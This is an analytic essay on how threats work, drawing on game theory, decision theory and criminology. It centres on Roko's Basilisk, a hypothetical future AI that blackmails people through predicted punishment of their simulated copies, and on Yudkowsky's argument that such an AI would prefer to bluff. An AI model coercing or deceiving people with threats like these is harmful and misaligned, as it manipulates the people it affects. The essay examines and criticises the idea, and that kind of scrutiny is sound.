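# Does a Threat Need Real Punishment, or Only Belief in It? Acausal Blackmail and Roko's Basilisk

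## What a threat consists of: belief, policy and punishment

A threat is a declared intention, or simply a disposition, to harm someone unless they comply with a demand. In a kidnapping for ransom, the kidnapper is the threatener, the family is the target, and the family pays because it expects the hostage to be harmed otherwise. If it pays and the hostage comes home, the harm it feared never takes place. So it may seem that only the family's expectation mattered, and not whether the kidnapper would really have killed the hostage.

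In acausal blackmail, the threatener sends no message and may not exist yet. The target works out by reasoning alone what the threatener would do to anyone who refused. The best-known example is Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes simulated copies of people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Nobody has heard from such an AI, so any force the threat has must come from what people believe it would do.

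The target's belief about what the threatener will do after a refusal is distinct from what the threatener is actually disposed to do. That disposition is the punishment policy, and a threatener has it or lacks it whether or not anyone ever refuses. Execution means carrying out the threatened punishment. A kidnapper who would kill if a ransom were refused, but whose victims' families always pay, has a punishment policy but never carries out the punishment.

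People can also believe a threat that has no policy behind it, in which case the threat is a bluff. The FBI's public warning *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) describes criminals who have no hostage but alter a photograph from social media to look like proof that they are holding the person, then text it to the relatives with a demand for money. Some set the picture to disappear, which leaves the relatives less time to notice a missing tattoo or an arm of the wrong length.

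Leaving aside targets that are only half convinced, and demands too costly to meet, the combinations are these:

| Does the target expect punishment? | Does the threatener have the policy? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The target complies. No punishment, because the target obeyed a sincere threat. |
| Yes | No | The target complies. No punishment, and none would have followed a refusal: a bluff. |
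| No | Yes | The target refuses and the threatener punishes. |
| No | No | The target refuses. No punishment, because the threat was empty. |

An onlooker who learns only that the family paid and the hostage is safe cannot tell whether the threat was sincere or a bluff, because the difference is in what the kidnapper would have done if the family had refused.

A sincere intention to punish is not a punishment policy either. The economist Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations sometimes bluff, but that they have also made threats in earnest and then changed their minds when the moment came. Such a government meant its threat but had no punishment policy, because its policy is what it would in fact have done.

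### When a target complies

Belief comes in degrees, and how much of it a threat needs depends on the stakes. Let c be the target's cost of complying and L its loss if the threatener punishes it. Suppose the target puts the chance of punishment at r if it refuses and at s if it complies. Refusing then carries an expected loss of r × L. Complying costs c for certain and still leaves an expected loss of s × L. A target that wants to keep its expected loss down should therefore comply when

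c < L × (r − s)

Take c = 10 and L = 100. If the target thinks the chance of punishment is 0.20 after a refusal and 0.05 after compliance, refusing adds 15 to its expected loss from punishment. That is more than the 10 it loses by complying, so it complies. If it thinks the chance after a refusal is only 0.12, refusing adds 7, and the target does better to refuse. With these values, the tipping point is a difference of 0.10 between the two chances.

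A threat's force depends on how much compliance reduces the expected punishment, not on how frightening the threatener is. A target that expects punishment with probability 0.95 if it refuses and 0.90 if it complies should refuse, because complying reduces its expected loss by only 5. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, applied the same subtraction to relations between states. The deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one. A credible threat therefore requires the target to expect both that it will be punished if it refuses and that it will be left alone if it complies. Myerson thought that very powerful states may find the second condition harder to meet, because their rivals suspect them of using their strength whenever it suits them.

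The inequality does not include the threatener's actual policy. That policy can influence the target only by changing r or s, which a doctored photograph can also change.

### The threatener's problem

Let b be what the threatener gains if the target complies, and k what it loses by punishing. Once the target has refused, the threatener can no longer gain b, and punishing would only lose it k. A threatener that considers only the future consequences of its actions will therefore not punish, and a target that foresees this will refuse.

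The game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced a test, subgame perfection, that identifies threats of this kind. It is stricter than Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing its own plan alone. "Comply" for the target and "punish any refusal" for the threatener can form a Nash equilibrium if c is smaller than L, because the target gives up c to avoid losing L, and the threatener gains b without losing k. Subgame perfection also requires each player's plan to be its best course from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The plan to punish fails this test because, after a refusal, the threatener would be better off by k if it did not punish.

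Selten's *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976) models ransom demands. In the game, as restated in *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017), the kidnapper demands a sum D, the family offers an amount C, and the police later catch the kidnapper with probability q whether the hostage lives or dies. Killing the hostage forfeits the ransom and makes capture no less unpleasant, so a kidnapper acting in his own interest never kills. To give the threat any force, Selten had to add a chance that the kidnapper kills against his own interest. That chance is a × (1 − C/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1, so it equals a if the family offers nothing and falls to zero if the family offers the full sum.

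The kidnapper's best demand is then a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q), where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies. The formula divides by 1 − q because the family gets its money back if the police make an arrest, so it is willing to pay more. With W = 100 and q = 0.2, the demand is about 42 if a is 0.5 and about 11 if a is 0.1, and it approaches zero as a does. The family pays the demand in full, which makes the chance of a killing zero, but the size of the ransom still depends on how likely a killing would have been had the family offered less.

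Selten gave both players full knowledge of the game, so the family's belief about a is correct by assumption, and the ransom looks like the effect of the policy alone, without any execution. A family that wrongly believed a was 0.5 would pay the same 42 to a kidnapper who would never have hurt anyone.

The classic remedy for the threatener's problem is commitment, which means fixing in advance what a party will do so that it does not choose again when the time comes. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, pointed out that a threatener may have no incentive to punish either before or after a refusal and still have a good reason to bind himself beforehand, since "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". He might sign a contract with a third party that makes backing down expensive, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out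 the threat. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop leaves only the other driver able to prevent a crash. A threatener can also stake his reputation if there are later targets to impress. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that Selten and his collaborator John Harsanyi credited Schelling with being the first to show how important the ability to commit is.

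A commitment must still bind the threatener after the target refuses, when both sides would prefer to undo it. Schelling treated it as a penalty that the threatener imposes on himself for backing down. If he loses k = 30 by punishing, a bond of 20 that he forfeits by backing down changes nothing, because he still loses less by backing down. With a bond of 40, he loses less by punishing, and a target that knows about the bond can work this out.

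Committing to punish is also a gamble. If the target complies with probability p, a committed threatener expects p × b − (1 − p) × k. With b = 10 and k = 30, the commitment is worthwhile only if the target is more than 75 per cent likely to give in. A bluffer facing an equally convinced target expects p × b, because a bluffer doesn't carry out the punishment. For the threatener, a real policy is therefore worth having only if it makes the target more likely to comply than a bluff would, and by enough to cover the expected loss from punishing. Schelling wrote that some notion of commitment must lie behind a threat, but that it may be "real or fake", so long as the target sees at least the appearance of one.

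A threat can influence its target only if the target hears of it. A kidnapper who cannot reach the victim's relatives cannot expect a ransom. Schelling therefore suggested a law to confine all interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, though he admitted that the idea was perhaps impractical.

### What "acausal" adds

Confinement would not protect the target of acausal blackmail, because the target learns of the threat by predicting the threatener, without receiving a message. Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice that matters because someone predicts it. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000; the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take that box alone,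 and otherwise left it empty. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. But if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, players who take one box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its adherents take both boxes, since nothing they do now can alter the contents. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a CDT agent as imagining that the rest of the world stays fixed while only its own action varies. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as evidence, and favours one box because taking it would be good news about what is inside. The logical decision theories also favour one box, but because an agent following them counts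 the effects of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, including in the predictor's forecast. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, the forum's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) and the cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later added functional decision theory (FDT).

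Whether taking one box is rational remains in dispute. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz grants that anyone able to bind themselves to one box before the prediction should do it, but he holds that they would later be executing a plan rather than making a decision. He also doubts that FDT agents do better overall. Which disposition earns more depends on which predictors there are. For example, a second predictor might fill the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone facing that predictor takes both boxes, but the habitual two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and the one-boxers with $1,000.

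In acausal blackmail, the target corresponds to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because it has to forecast what the threatener will do and acts first. The threatener corresponds to the player, who chooses after the target has complied or refused. Punishing a refusal leaves the threatener worse off by k, much as leaving the transparent box behind leaves the player $1,000 worse off. A threatener that follows CDT therefore won't punish, and a target that knows this can safely refuse. EDT gives the threatener no reason to punish either, because it can already see that the target refused, as if both boxes were transparent. Schwarz notes that EDT recommends taking both boxes in that version of Newcomb's problem. A threatener that follows a logical decision theory may still punish if it regards its decision as the very thing the target was predicting. Its decision theory would then give it the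 commitment that Schelling's threatener had to arrange through contracts and agents.

That holds only if the target predicts well. Newcomb's predictor is almost never wrong, but a person trying to guess the thoughts of a threatener they have never met may be wrong about nearly everything. Such a person can comply with a threat that the threatener has no policy of carrying out. By the definition above, that threat is a bluff, even though nobody set out to deceive them.

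## Roko's argument of 2010 and the objection that punishment would come too late

Roko's readers were in this position, trying to guess the thoughts of a machine that nobody had built. On 23 July 2010 Roko, then a prolific contributor to LessWrong, published a post on the site called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". According to RationalWiki, which has covered the affair at length and with little sympathy for the forum, he was then an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post was about money, as was one he had written the day before about donors who thought SIAI's work was the most important in the world and wanted to give it everything without neglecting their families. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over how much the donors were giving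 away.

SIAI hoped to see a superintelligent AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). This was Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they had made their values consistent and had time to improve them. Roko's argument about such an AI has five steps:

1. The AI would want to have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them had it arrived earlier.
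2. Donations help to bring it about. Money spent on reducing existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity, makes a future with a benevolent AI more likely.
3. Some people know this and still give less than they could. If they foresaw a punishment for it, they would give more.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to adopt a policy of punishing them. Roko wrote that it "may have precommitted to punish" potential donors who knew about existential risks and did not give all of their disposable income.
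5. Anyone who foresees this policy has a reason to give.

The AI in this argument is benevolent. Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians judge an act by the total welfare it produces, and the lives saved by the AI's earlier arrival could outweigh the suffering of some donors. He imagined a world that would be pleasant for everyone who had ignored existential risk and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to reduce it. The AI would spare the ignorant because a punishment they never foresaw could not have changed what they gave. Roko added that people who give more out of fear make the AI even more likely to want to punish them, presumably because they have shown that the threat works on them.

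Many of these donors would be dead before the AI existed. RationalWiki explains that the AI would build simulated copies of them, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the copies for it. The punishment is a loss to the donor only if the donor cares what happens to a copy. Yudkowsky held that an exact copy of a person is that same person, and many of the people troubled by the idea seem to have agreed. Someone who is indifferent to copies has an L of zero and no reason to pay, even if they are certain that the AI would punish.

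Schelling's threatener signs his contract before the target decides. Roko's AI cannot precommit in this way, because it does not exist until long after the donors have given their money or kept it. Either its builders must write the punishment policy into it, or its decision theory must lead it to act as though it had bound itself in advance. Roko relied on the second possibility and took the theory from Yudkowsky's work on TDT.

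He also proposed a cheap way to avoid punishment, which explains the "Quantum Billionaire" in the title. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe. A donor who buys a lottery ticket and firmly commits to giving any winnings to AI research therefore wins in some branch and donates the money there. Roko argued that this would count as doing one's part. If it does, c falls from a person's whole disposable income to the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

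Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build such an AI, not as an appeal for donations, as Bensinger (2015) pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would send a mob to storm SIAI's gates rather than bring in money, Roko agreed and said that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that could not use negative incentives against people who reduce existential risk. Bensinger attributed the common misreading to a logical error. A person can accept that a certain AI would punish non-donors if built, and conclude that nobody should build it. He added that the sites that describe the argument as a way to raise money never cite anyone who used it that way.

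The threat Roko describes is meant to hasten the creation of an AI, and this purpose also exposes a weakness. A kidnapper's victims cannot prevent the kidnapper from ever existing, but Roko's targets can work against the creation of the AI that threatens them. If enough of them do, the threat delays the AI, and b, the threatener's gain, becomes a loss.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong explains the mechanism with two agents, Alice, who lives first, and Bob, who will exist later. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows his source code exactly and is certain that he will exist. For her, the chance of punishment is 1 if she refuses and 0 if she pays, so she should pay whenever c is smaller than L.

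Alice's belief also depends on what Bob would do. If Bob's code contained no instruction to punish, she would see that and keep her money. Tracking, as the term is used here, is how much a target's belief would differ if the threatener's punishment policy were different. Alice's tracking is perfect, so Bob cannot bluff her. The relatives who receive a doctored photograph of a hostage have no tracking, because they believe there is a hostage whether or not there is one.

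If Bob carries out a fixed instruction, then whoever wrote the instruction made the commitment for him, and Bob's decision theory makes no difference. The case is harder if Bob chooses whether to punish. If he follows CDT, he treats Alice's decision as already settled and, like any CDT threatener, won't accept a loss of k to punish her. Alice can see this in his code, so she refuses.

A Bob who follows a logical decision theory reasons differently. LessWrong explains how with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each. If both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting because it pays more whatever the other player does, $15 instead of $10 if the other cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. But if the other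 player is an exact copy, both must make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. An agent that takes this into account cooperates.

Alice has an accurate model of Bob in her head, so she is in a sense running a copy of him, and that copy has already produced whatever decision Bob makes about refusals. Suppose b = 10 and k = 30, as before. If Bob's procedure returns "punish refusals", Alice's model of it does too, so she pays and he gains 10 without punishing anyone. If the procedure returns "spare her", she keeps her money and he gains nothing. Bob therefore adopts the punishment policy, comparing only 10 with 0. He leaves out the 30 he would lose by punishing her because he expects never to have to do it.

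This is why Bob can *seemingly* blackmail Alice, but the calculation assumes that she gives in once she sees the policy. If she would refuse whatever the code contained, Bob would lose 30 and gain nothing from the policy, so under the same decision theory he would leave her alone. LessWrong therefore distinguishes following through on an acausal threat from giving in to one. Several decision theories allow an agent to follow through, but that does not mean the agent would give in. Nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory leads an agent to give in.

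Alice doesn't need an unusual decision theory to pay. Her payment comes before Bob's response and causes it, so a CDT Alice who has read his code would pay too. Only Bob's influence on Alice is acausal. Whether the basilisk threatens a reader therefore depends on the decision theory the AI follows, not the reader's own. A reader who follows CDT but expects a future AI to follow a logical decision theory is no safer than Alice if the other assumptions hold. The journalist David Auerbach, writing in *Slate* in 2014, thought instead that the basilisk poses no threat to people who don't subscribe to the theories behind it.

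The other assumptions are demanding. Alice has Bob's exact code and is certain that he will exist, but Roko's readers did not have the AI's code and could not be certain that it would exist. Roko suggested that people who had thought about his argument would have a better chance of simulating the AI in their heads. RationalWiki compares this to an ant modelling a human.

### Punishing after the fact

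Commenters on LessWrong objected at the time that once the AI existed, it would have no reason to torture anyone for having failed to help. The torture would use up resources and could not make the AI arrive any earlier.

Roko's AI faces a more severe form of the kidnapper's problem from Selten's game. A kidnapper can hope that a family which has refused will change its mind, but Roko's AI wants to have existed earlier, and nothing it does after it exists can bring that about. It also has no further donors to frighten, at least if all it wanted from them was its own creation. Benevolence gives it another reason not to punish, because an AI that cares about people would count their suffering as a loss on top of the computing power it used. In Roko's argument, the lives saved by an earlier arrival were supposed to outweigh that suffering, but after a refusal there are no such lives left to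 save. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could properly call such an AI friendly, or even utilitarian, since torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values.

In a 2014 Reddit thread quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky called the lack of any incentive to carry out the threat the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk. He wrote that, in terms of causal decision theory (CDT), a future punishment cannot cause anyone to have behaved better in the past.

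The objection succeeds for an AI that follows CDT. But it assumes that only an act's causal effects can give an agent a reason to perform it, and anyone who rejects CDT rejects that assumption. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player's partner may have already cooperated, but only after predicting that she would cooperate too. She now gets $10 if she cooperates and $15 if she defects, and neither choice can change what her partner did. Her cooperation would come too late in the same sense as Bob's punishment. Someone who thinks she should still cooperate, because her partner was responding to what she would do, cannot dismiss the punishment merely because it comes afterwards.

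Yudkowsky accepted this consequence. He wrote that if blackmail is formalised in the same way as the prisoner's dilemma, most challenges to the view that rational players always defect also challenge the first obvious reason why the basilisk would fail. His own theory was one of those challenges, and he said this was why the affair had happened on his forum.

The two cases still differ in when the sacrifice is made. The cooperating player makes hers when her partner has correctly predicted her and cooperated, so it is part of an exchange from which both gain. A blackmailer has to make one only when its threat has failed. By then it knows that its policy did not move this target, either because the target misread it or because the target would not give in to anyone. To go ahead with the punishment, it has to think the policy was worth having because of its effect on other targets, or because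 of what this one might have done.

### An AI that would rather bluff

Yudkowsky's second objection in the 2014 statement is meant to hold even if the AI follows a logical decision theory rather than CDT. He argued that an AI in a position to blackmail people "would much prefer to have you believe that it is blackmailing you" and then not use any resources to carry out the threat.

He compared this to the temptation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player does best if the other player cooperates, believing "he will cooperate if and only if I do", and the first player then defects and takes the $15. In Roko's scenario, defecting corresponds to torturing nobody. The AI lets people believe in the threat, collects whatever they give out of fear, and saves the resources that torture would have taken.

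A player who defects on a trusting partner is $5 better off every time, but a bluffer saves k only on the targets who refuse. Roko's scenario would have many refusers, since he guessed that half of the people working on existential risk might end up punished. With b = 10, k = 30 and half the targets refusing, an AI that really punishes loses 10 per target on average, while a bluffer believed by the same people would gain 5.

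A target can work this out as well as the AI can. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows that the other would like to be trusted and then defect has no reason to trust him without, in Yudkowsky's words, "some very strong knowledge" about him. Likewise, the basilisk's target has no reason to believe the threat without knowing the AI well enough to tell whether it would punish people or would only like them to think so. Alice gets this kind of knowledge about Bob by reading his code. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were deliberately trying to.

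Yudkowsky allowed that two AIs might manage to verify each other's intentions if they knew each other thoroughly and badly wanted to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have a motive to try, because verification gets them $10 each instead of $1. The target of blackmail has the opposite motive. If Alice never looks at Bob's code, his policy cannot influence her and he gains nothing by having it. If she studies him closely enough to confirm that he would punish her, she makes the policy worth having, and she ends up paying c. He asked why anyone would go to such trouble to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

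His objection therefore depends on the claims that the AI would rather bluff and that human targets cannot tell a bluff from a real threat. The second claim is more important. Bob would also rather bluff if he could, but that doesn't help Alice, because she can see that he isn't bluffing. The AI's preference for bluffing helps only a target who knows about it and cannot check what the AI would do.

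Yudkowsky said he was withholding other obstacles to the basilisk in case this argument had a flaw, so readers can assess only part of his case. He was reluctant to publish even this part, because explaining why an idea fails also tells people what they would have to fix. He concluded that, so far as he knew, the basilisk did not work.

### The warning of 2010

Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had sounded much less calm. In a comment under Roko's post, partly in capital letters, he called Roko an idiot and told him not to think in detail about superintelligences that might be considering whether to blackmail him. He wrote that only such thinking could give them a reason to carry out the threat. He was banning the post partly to avoid giving distant superintelligences "a motive to follow through on blackmail" against people who thought about them too closely.

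Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within four hours, according to RationalWiki, and banned the topic, partly to spare readers the nightmares it had reportedly given one person at SIAI. He later called the deletion "a huge mistake". He said he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in being exposed to it. The ban lasted until October 2015. LessWrong acknowledges that it had the opposite of its intended effect, because other websites spread the story along with the assumption that the forum's users had accepted the argument.

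Yudkowsky's two statements seem to conflict, but they are consistent if the "sufficient detail" of 2010 is the same thing as the "very strong knowledge" of 2014. In 2010 he warned that thinking about the AI could give it a reason to punish, and in 2014 he argued that it would rather not punish anyone and that the threat fails. A punishment policy is useful to the AI only if the target's belief depends on that policy, which requires the target to model the AI accurately. The 2010 comment was about what would follow if somebody could do this, and in 2014 he added that nobody can. Even in 2010 he had said in passing that he doubted whether anyone foolish enough to try would know the sufficient detail, and that he wasn't sure he knew it himself.

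What the 2010 comment leaves out is the person who thinks about the AI just enough to be afraid of it. This table gives the AI's best course with three kinds of target, assuming that it can act on predictions in the way Bob does:

| Target | What the target expects after a refusal | What serves the AI best |
|---|---|---|
| Has never thought about the AI | No punishment | No policy, since nothing it does can influence this target |
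| Has a vague and frightening picture of it | Punishment, whatever the AI would really do | A bluff |
| Can model it accurately, and would give in | Whatever the AI would really do | A real punishment policy |

Yudkowsky's warning was about people like Alice, who can model the threatener accurately. If he was right in 2014, there are no such people. The readers Roko's post frightened had only a vague picture of the AI. They would have been just as frightened of an AI that had no intention of hurting anyone, so their fear gave it no motive to punish them.

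Those readers are also the ones a bluff could get money from. If Yudkowsky is right that the AI would prefer to bluff, a reader who follows his reasoning will expect a bluff and refuse, so the threat gets the AI nothing. But a reader who has not thought of this may send a cheque, and the AI then has what it wanted without ever having had a punishment policy. This leaves open whether the preference for bluffing defeats the threat or shows that belief is enough.

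## Courts and chain stores: punishing now so that later threats are believed

A government that threatens criminals with prison also has reason to want them to believe the threat without having to carry it out. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded classical utilitarianism, explained why in *The Rationale of Punishment*. He distinguished a punishment's real value, the suffering a calm and fully informed observer would find in it, from its apparent value, how bad it looks to someone tempted to commit a crime. Real punishment makes somebody suffer, but only apparent punishment can deter a crime, because the decision to commit it comes before any suffering. Bentham drew the same distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789).

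He concluded that a state should make its punishments look as severe as possible while inflicting as little suffering as possible. If hanging a dummy frightened the public as much as hanging a man, it would be "folly or cruelty" ever to hang the man. He also imagined a state that punishes every offender without anyone else knowing. Its prisoners would suffer as much as ever, but the state would achieve nothing beyond reforming or disabling a few of them, because no offender would have seen the punishment coming. For the same reason, Roko's AI spares people who never thought about it.

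Bentham still wanted the state to inflict some real punishments, "for the sake of producing the appearance". His only other reasons for punishing were to reform offenders and compensate victims. On this view, punishment beyond those two purposes is only a way of producing belief, and a state that could produce the same belief with less punishment should do so.

### Faking the punishment

Suppose a government claims to hang murderers but secretly sends them to live in comfort on a remote island. As long as nobody finds out, it gets the deterrence that Bentham called the profit of punishment, while inflicting very little suffering.

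Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, considered a related deception. E. F. Carritt had objected that a utilitarian should be willing to hang an innocent man if a very cruel crime became common, the police could catch none of the criminals, and everyone would believe the man guilty. Rawls replied that Carritt had not said who would have the authority to do this. He therefore described an institution called "telishment", which lets senior judges have an innocent person tried and condemned when they think it would benefit society. They must consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature, and they may act only during a wave of similar crimes.

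Telishment makes an innocent person suffer, whereas the convicts on the island are guilty and only appear to suffer. But both require officials to hide what they are doing, and many of Rawls's objections are about this secrecy. He asked what could check such officials, and how anyone could tell whether they were acting within their authority. Citizens who knew the institution existed would wonder whether a convict was guilty, whether to feel sorry for him, and whether the same thing might happen to them.

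That last worry weakens the threat because it raises s, the chance of being punished despite complying. In the earlier example, with c = 10, L = 100, r = 0.20 and s = 0.05, refusing added 15 to the target's expected loss from punishment. Suppose that telishment raises r to 0.22, because more crimes seem to end in a conviction, but also raises s to 0.14. Breaking the law now adds only 8, which is less than the 10 lost by obeying. Rawls compared punishment to a system of prices. An institution that "punishes" the innocent is like a shop where prices change at random and customers learn the price only after they have agreed to buy.

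The island has a different weakness. If the secret gets out, r falls, and the murderers themselves know the secret. If the government lets them go home, they can tell their friends that murderers get a free holiday. If it keeps them on the island for life to stop them talking, it is punishing them, though less harshly than by hanging.

Rawls mainly wanted to separate the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act within it. A legislator sets penalties to prevent future crimes, but a judge sentences someone for breaking the law. This division also helps with the threatener's problem. A judge who considered only future consequences might see no point in imprisoning a burglar who is unlikely to steal again. The state gives the decision to an official who must base it on the past crime, just as Schelling's threatener handed his decision to an agent.

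### Whether beliefs follow real punishment

How soon faking punishments would backfire on a government depends on how closely people's beliefs about punishment follow what it actually does. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) tested that connection in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*. They telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States and asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was in their county for criminal homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They then compared the answers with data on actual punishment from 1988 to 1998.

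Five measures of punishment for each of the four crimes gave 20 estimates of whether more real punishment went with more perceived punishment. Two were significantly positive, one was significantly negative, and the other 17 were not significantly different from zero. If there were no link, tests at the usual 5 per cent level would still produce about one significant result in 20.

In *Arrested Development*, Pickett and Roche (2016) reported that none of several earlier studies had found evidence that perceived risk is related to objective risk. In one of those studies, *Deterrence and Macro-Level Perceptions of Punishment Risks*, Kleck and Barnes (2013) asked whether people's views might be accurate collectively even if individuals are wrong. Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, complained that studies comparing crime rates with punishment levels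 across whole populations simply assume that perceived and objective risk are related.

The survey suggests that a county could punish noticeably less than its neighbours without most residents realising. It does not show that the threat of prison deters nobody. People in every county might fear prison equally, and most of them have little reason to know the average sentence for local robbers.

Two campaigns against drunk driving show that people can overestimate or underestimate the real risk of punishment. *Perceptual Deterrence*, a research review by Tyler (2024), describes a 1982 study by Ross of a publicised crackdown. Drunk driving fell at first, but the true risk of detection stayed low even during the crackdown, and offending returned to its old level when the public recognised this. In Stockton, California, special patrols raised the risk of arrest to nearly ten times the average.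 According to *Using Computer Models to Predict Prevention Policy Outcomes*, crashes involving alcohol declined after the news media drew attention to the patrols and increased again when the publicity faded. The risk of arrest was still higher than before the patrols, but drivers had forgotten about it.

People seem to learn more from what happens to them than from outside influences. *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime* (Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart, 2022) cites Lochner's finding that people think arrest more likely after being arrested and less likely after getting away with a crime, but respond little to outside influences. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2022) uses speed-camera records covering more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of reoffending by 70 per cent.

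Philippe (2024), in *Learning by offending*, studied who learned from a French law that drastically increased sentences for one type of repeat offence. Media coverage of the law did not seem to affect crime in the short run. Offenders with first-hand experience of the law later committed significantly fewer of the crimes it targeted but as many of the others as before, so they had apparently learned what the law covered rather than just become more afraid of the courts. Their co-defendants learned it too, but defendants in the courtroom at the same time for a different case did not.

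An earlier working paper from the same project, Philippe's *How far do criminal understand the criminal law?*, reported that the law at first deterred the crimes it did not target as much as those it did. Philippe took this as a sign that distorted publicity can mislead people, though not for long. Since the published article found no short-run effect of the coverage, the French case is weak evidence that even a brief bluff can work.

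Apel (2022), in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that people know legal penalties imperfectly but notice changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that matters to them personally. Some people therefore track actual punishment more closely than others. A government that faked its punishments might deceive law-abiding citizens for years, but the people it convicted and their accomplices would know almost at once.

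Tyler adds that the perceived likelihood of punishment influences people more than its severity does, and he cites a suggestion that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect. In the inequality c < L × (r − s), doubling the loss makes up for halving the difference in chances, but people don't seem to make that trade. If findings about ordinary crime carry over, people respond least to threats like Roko's, which combine a terrible punishment with a remote chance of it.

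### Twenty towns

Punishing a burglar can't undo the burglary, but one common reason to do it anyway is the effect on other people. Miceli and colleagues quote the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that the law has to carry out its threats so that others might "believe and tremble". Game theorists have studied this reasoning with a story about a shop from Selten's *The chain store paradox* (1978).

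A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one potential competitor must decide whether to open a shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each can see what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the store can either share the market or start a price war. The payoffs in each town are these:

| What happens | Competitor gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
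| The competitor enters and the store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

The store wants to threaten a price war against anyone who enters. If the threat works, the store gains b = 3, the difference between 5 and 2. Carrying it out costs k = 2. A competitor gives up c = 1 by staying out and loses L = 2 if there is a price war, so it should stay out if it thinks the chance of a price war is more than one half.

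In a single town, the threat fails for the same reason the kidnapper's did. Once a competitor has entered, the store does better by sharing the market than by fighting. With 20 towns, fighting early looks much more sensible. A store that always shares earns 2 in every town, or 40 in total. If it fought the first five competitors and scared off the other 15, it would earn 75.

But suppose that everyone knows the payoffs and reasons perfectly. In the twentieth town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares, and the competitor, knowing this, enters. In the nineteenth town a fight could be worthwhile only if it discouraged the twentieth competitor, who will enter in any case. The store therefore shares there too, and the nineteenth competitor also enters. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor enters and the store never fights.

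Selten called this a paradox because the logic seems sound, yet a sensible person running the store would surely try to scare competitors off. He thought that explaining this behaviour required a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal proposed instead that players assign their own probabilities to every later move and work backwards from those. A competitor who thinks the store will probably fight then stays out, even if a rational store would not fight.

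### One chance in a hundred

Two papers from 1982 showed how the store's threat can be believable even if everyone is rational: *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both drop the assumption that competitors know what the store wants. Competitors instead allow a small probability, p, that the store is "tough", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. An ordinary store has the payoffs in the table but may be able to pass for a tough one.

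We can again reason backward from the last town, where only a tough store would fight. A competitor that enters gets 2 × (1 − p) on average, compared with 1 for staying out, so it stays out if p is more than 1/2.

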